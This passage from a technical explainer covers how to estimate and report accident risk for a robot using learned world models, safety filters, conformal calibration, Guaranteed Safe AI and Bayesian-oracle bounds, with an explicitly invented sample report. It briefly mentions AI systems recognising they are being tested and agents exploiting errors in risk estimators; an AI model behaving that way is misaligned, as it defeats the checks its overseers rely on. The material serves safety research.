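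That guarantee limits false alarms but does not establish what share of unfamiliar dangers the filter will catch, and Seo and colleagues state that it covers only this component. In a simulated task where a robot arm pulls a block from a stack, 41% of attempts failed without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. A version that used total variance instead of epistemic disagreement cut failures to 18% but left 28% of attempts unfinished, compared with 8% for UNISafe. A filter therefore changes the system whose risk is being estimated, so the rollouts and real trials should include it.

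The threshold also has to flag fewer familiar rollouts when the risk is smaller. If the engineer treats every flagged rollout as a possible accident and the true risk is 1 in 10,000, a threshold that flags 5% of familiar rollouts produces far more false alarms than there are accidents. Reducing the false alarm rate to 1 in 10,000 takes at least 9,999 held-out trajectories.

Conformal methods can also calibrate the risk estimate. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) used one to adjust the predicted probability that a camera-controlled car would stay on its track. They found that calibrated probabilities were easier to predict over long horizons than yes-or-no answers. They also had to keep adapting the network that evaluated safety, because predicted images drift away from the real images it was trained on.

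### Guarantees that rest on a world model

*Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues) proposes that developers of dangerous AI systems offer more than test results, mainly because tests can miss serious failures and test conditions may differ from real use, particularly if an AI system can recognise that it is being tested. Each system would come with a *world model* that describes its effects, a *safety specification* that states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification. This evidence may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

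The verifier only proves facts about the model. If a learned world model leaves out the oil, even a flawless proof that the robot stays on the dock doesn't account for it, and a small error per step guarantees little, as the bound $He$ shows. Dalrymple and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by requiring the model to cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution.

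A cautious model can do without frequencies by assuming, for example, that any pedestrian can step out at any moment. Ignoring reaction time, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² must then approach a pedestrian 10 m ahead at no more than 43 km/h, whether 2% of pedestrians step out or 0.002%. This is sound if the assumed limits on braking and walking speed are right, but the car will be slow wherever there are people. Assumptions about independence need the same scrutiny. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if their failures are independent, two sensors that each fail once in 1,000 trips fail together once in a million. If fog disables both once in 10,000 trips, they fail together at least 100 times as often as that.

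Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, address uncertainty about the world model itself. They start from a list of theories of the world, each with a prior probability, and update these probabilities on the data. Instead of averaging the theories' predictions of harm, they look for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic. Suppose the robot has three theories of the floor:

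| Theory | Probability after the data | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 0.1% |
| Damp | 8% | 2% |
| Oily | 2% | 30% |

The average risk is 0.85%. If the floor is in fact oily, that is 35 times too low.

The paper's more general bound allows data to depend on earlier data, as a robot's does. The bound is the highest risk under any theory whose probability is at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true risk never exceeds the bound. With three theories that started out equally likely and a $\delta$ of 5%, $\alpha$ must be below 1/60. The oily-floor theory is still included, so the bound is 30%.

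This protection requires more caution as the number of theories grows. Bengio and colleagues tested it on an agent that chose repeatedly among ten options and died if a reward exceeded a threshold. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so 95% confidence required an $\alpha$ below 1 in 20,000. The agent was safe at very low values of $\alpha$ but rejected almost every action, and it often died at high values. In between, the bound did about as well as averaging the theories, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer.

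A more basic difficulty is that the true theory has to be on the list, and no set of trained networks contains an exact description of a warehouse. Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is missing and the data are independent, belief concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, meaning those with the best expected log score. As the pedestrian example showed, a model can do well on that score while understating a rare danger tenfold. Bengio and colleagues also list other open problems, including how to calculate the probabilities at all for large models, how to limit excessive caution, and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in a learned risk estimator.

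An engineer can still use the idea without the guarantee, by reporting the highest estimate alongside the average. If five networks estimate the risk at 1, 1, 2, 2 and 14 in 10,000, the average is 4 in 10,000. If the report also includes the 14, the reader can then see that one plausible model gives a much higher estimate.

### What to put in the report

The table lists what a risk report should state, with invented entries for the robot.

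| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and unit | Fall from the dock, per delivery of 80 time steps |
| Severity | Two-metre drop of an 80 kg robot; injuries to people below not modelled |
| System | Versions of the policy, safety filter and world model; temperature, guidance scale and denoising steps |
| Conditions | Indoor dock, loads up to 50 kg; excludes rain and collisions with forklifts |
| Risk in the model | 4 in 100,000, from 5,000 weighted rollouts with 100 falls |
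| Frequency of the hazard | Oil in 10 of 10,000 floor checks |
| Correction | 200 paired runs raised the chance of a fall on oil from 4% to 10% |
| Corrected risk | 10 in 100,000, range 3 to 25 |
| Other causes | No falls in 300,000 rollouts on clean floors, so below 1 in 100,000 in the model |
| Disagreement between models | Highest of five networks: 14 in 100,000 before correction |
| Unfamiliar situations | 30 in 100,000 rollouts exceeded the disagreement threshold |
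| Selection | Plan chosen from 100; all figures come from new rollouts |
| Real record | No falls in 3,000 deliveries, so probably below 1 in 1,000 |
| Valid until | Any change to the system, the floor or the loads |

The range of 3 to 25 covers only the uncertainty from the number of floor checks and the number of paired runs, not from the unfamiliar situations. If all of those situations ended in falls, the central estimate would rise from 10 to 40 in 100,000. Someone deciding whether to let people work below the dock should therefore ask about them before asking for more rollouts.
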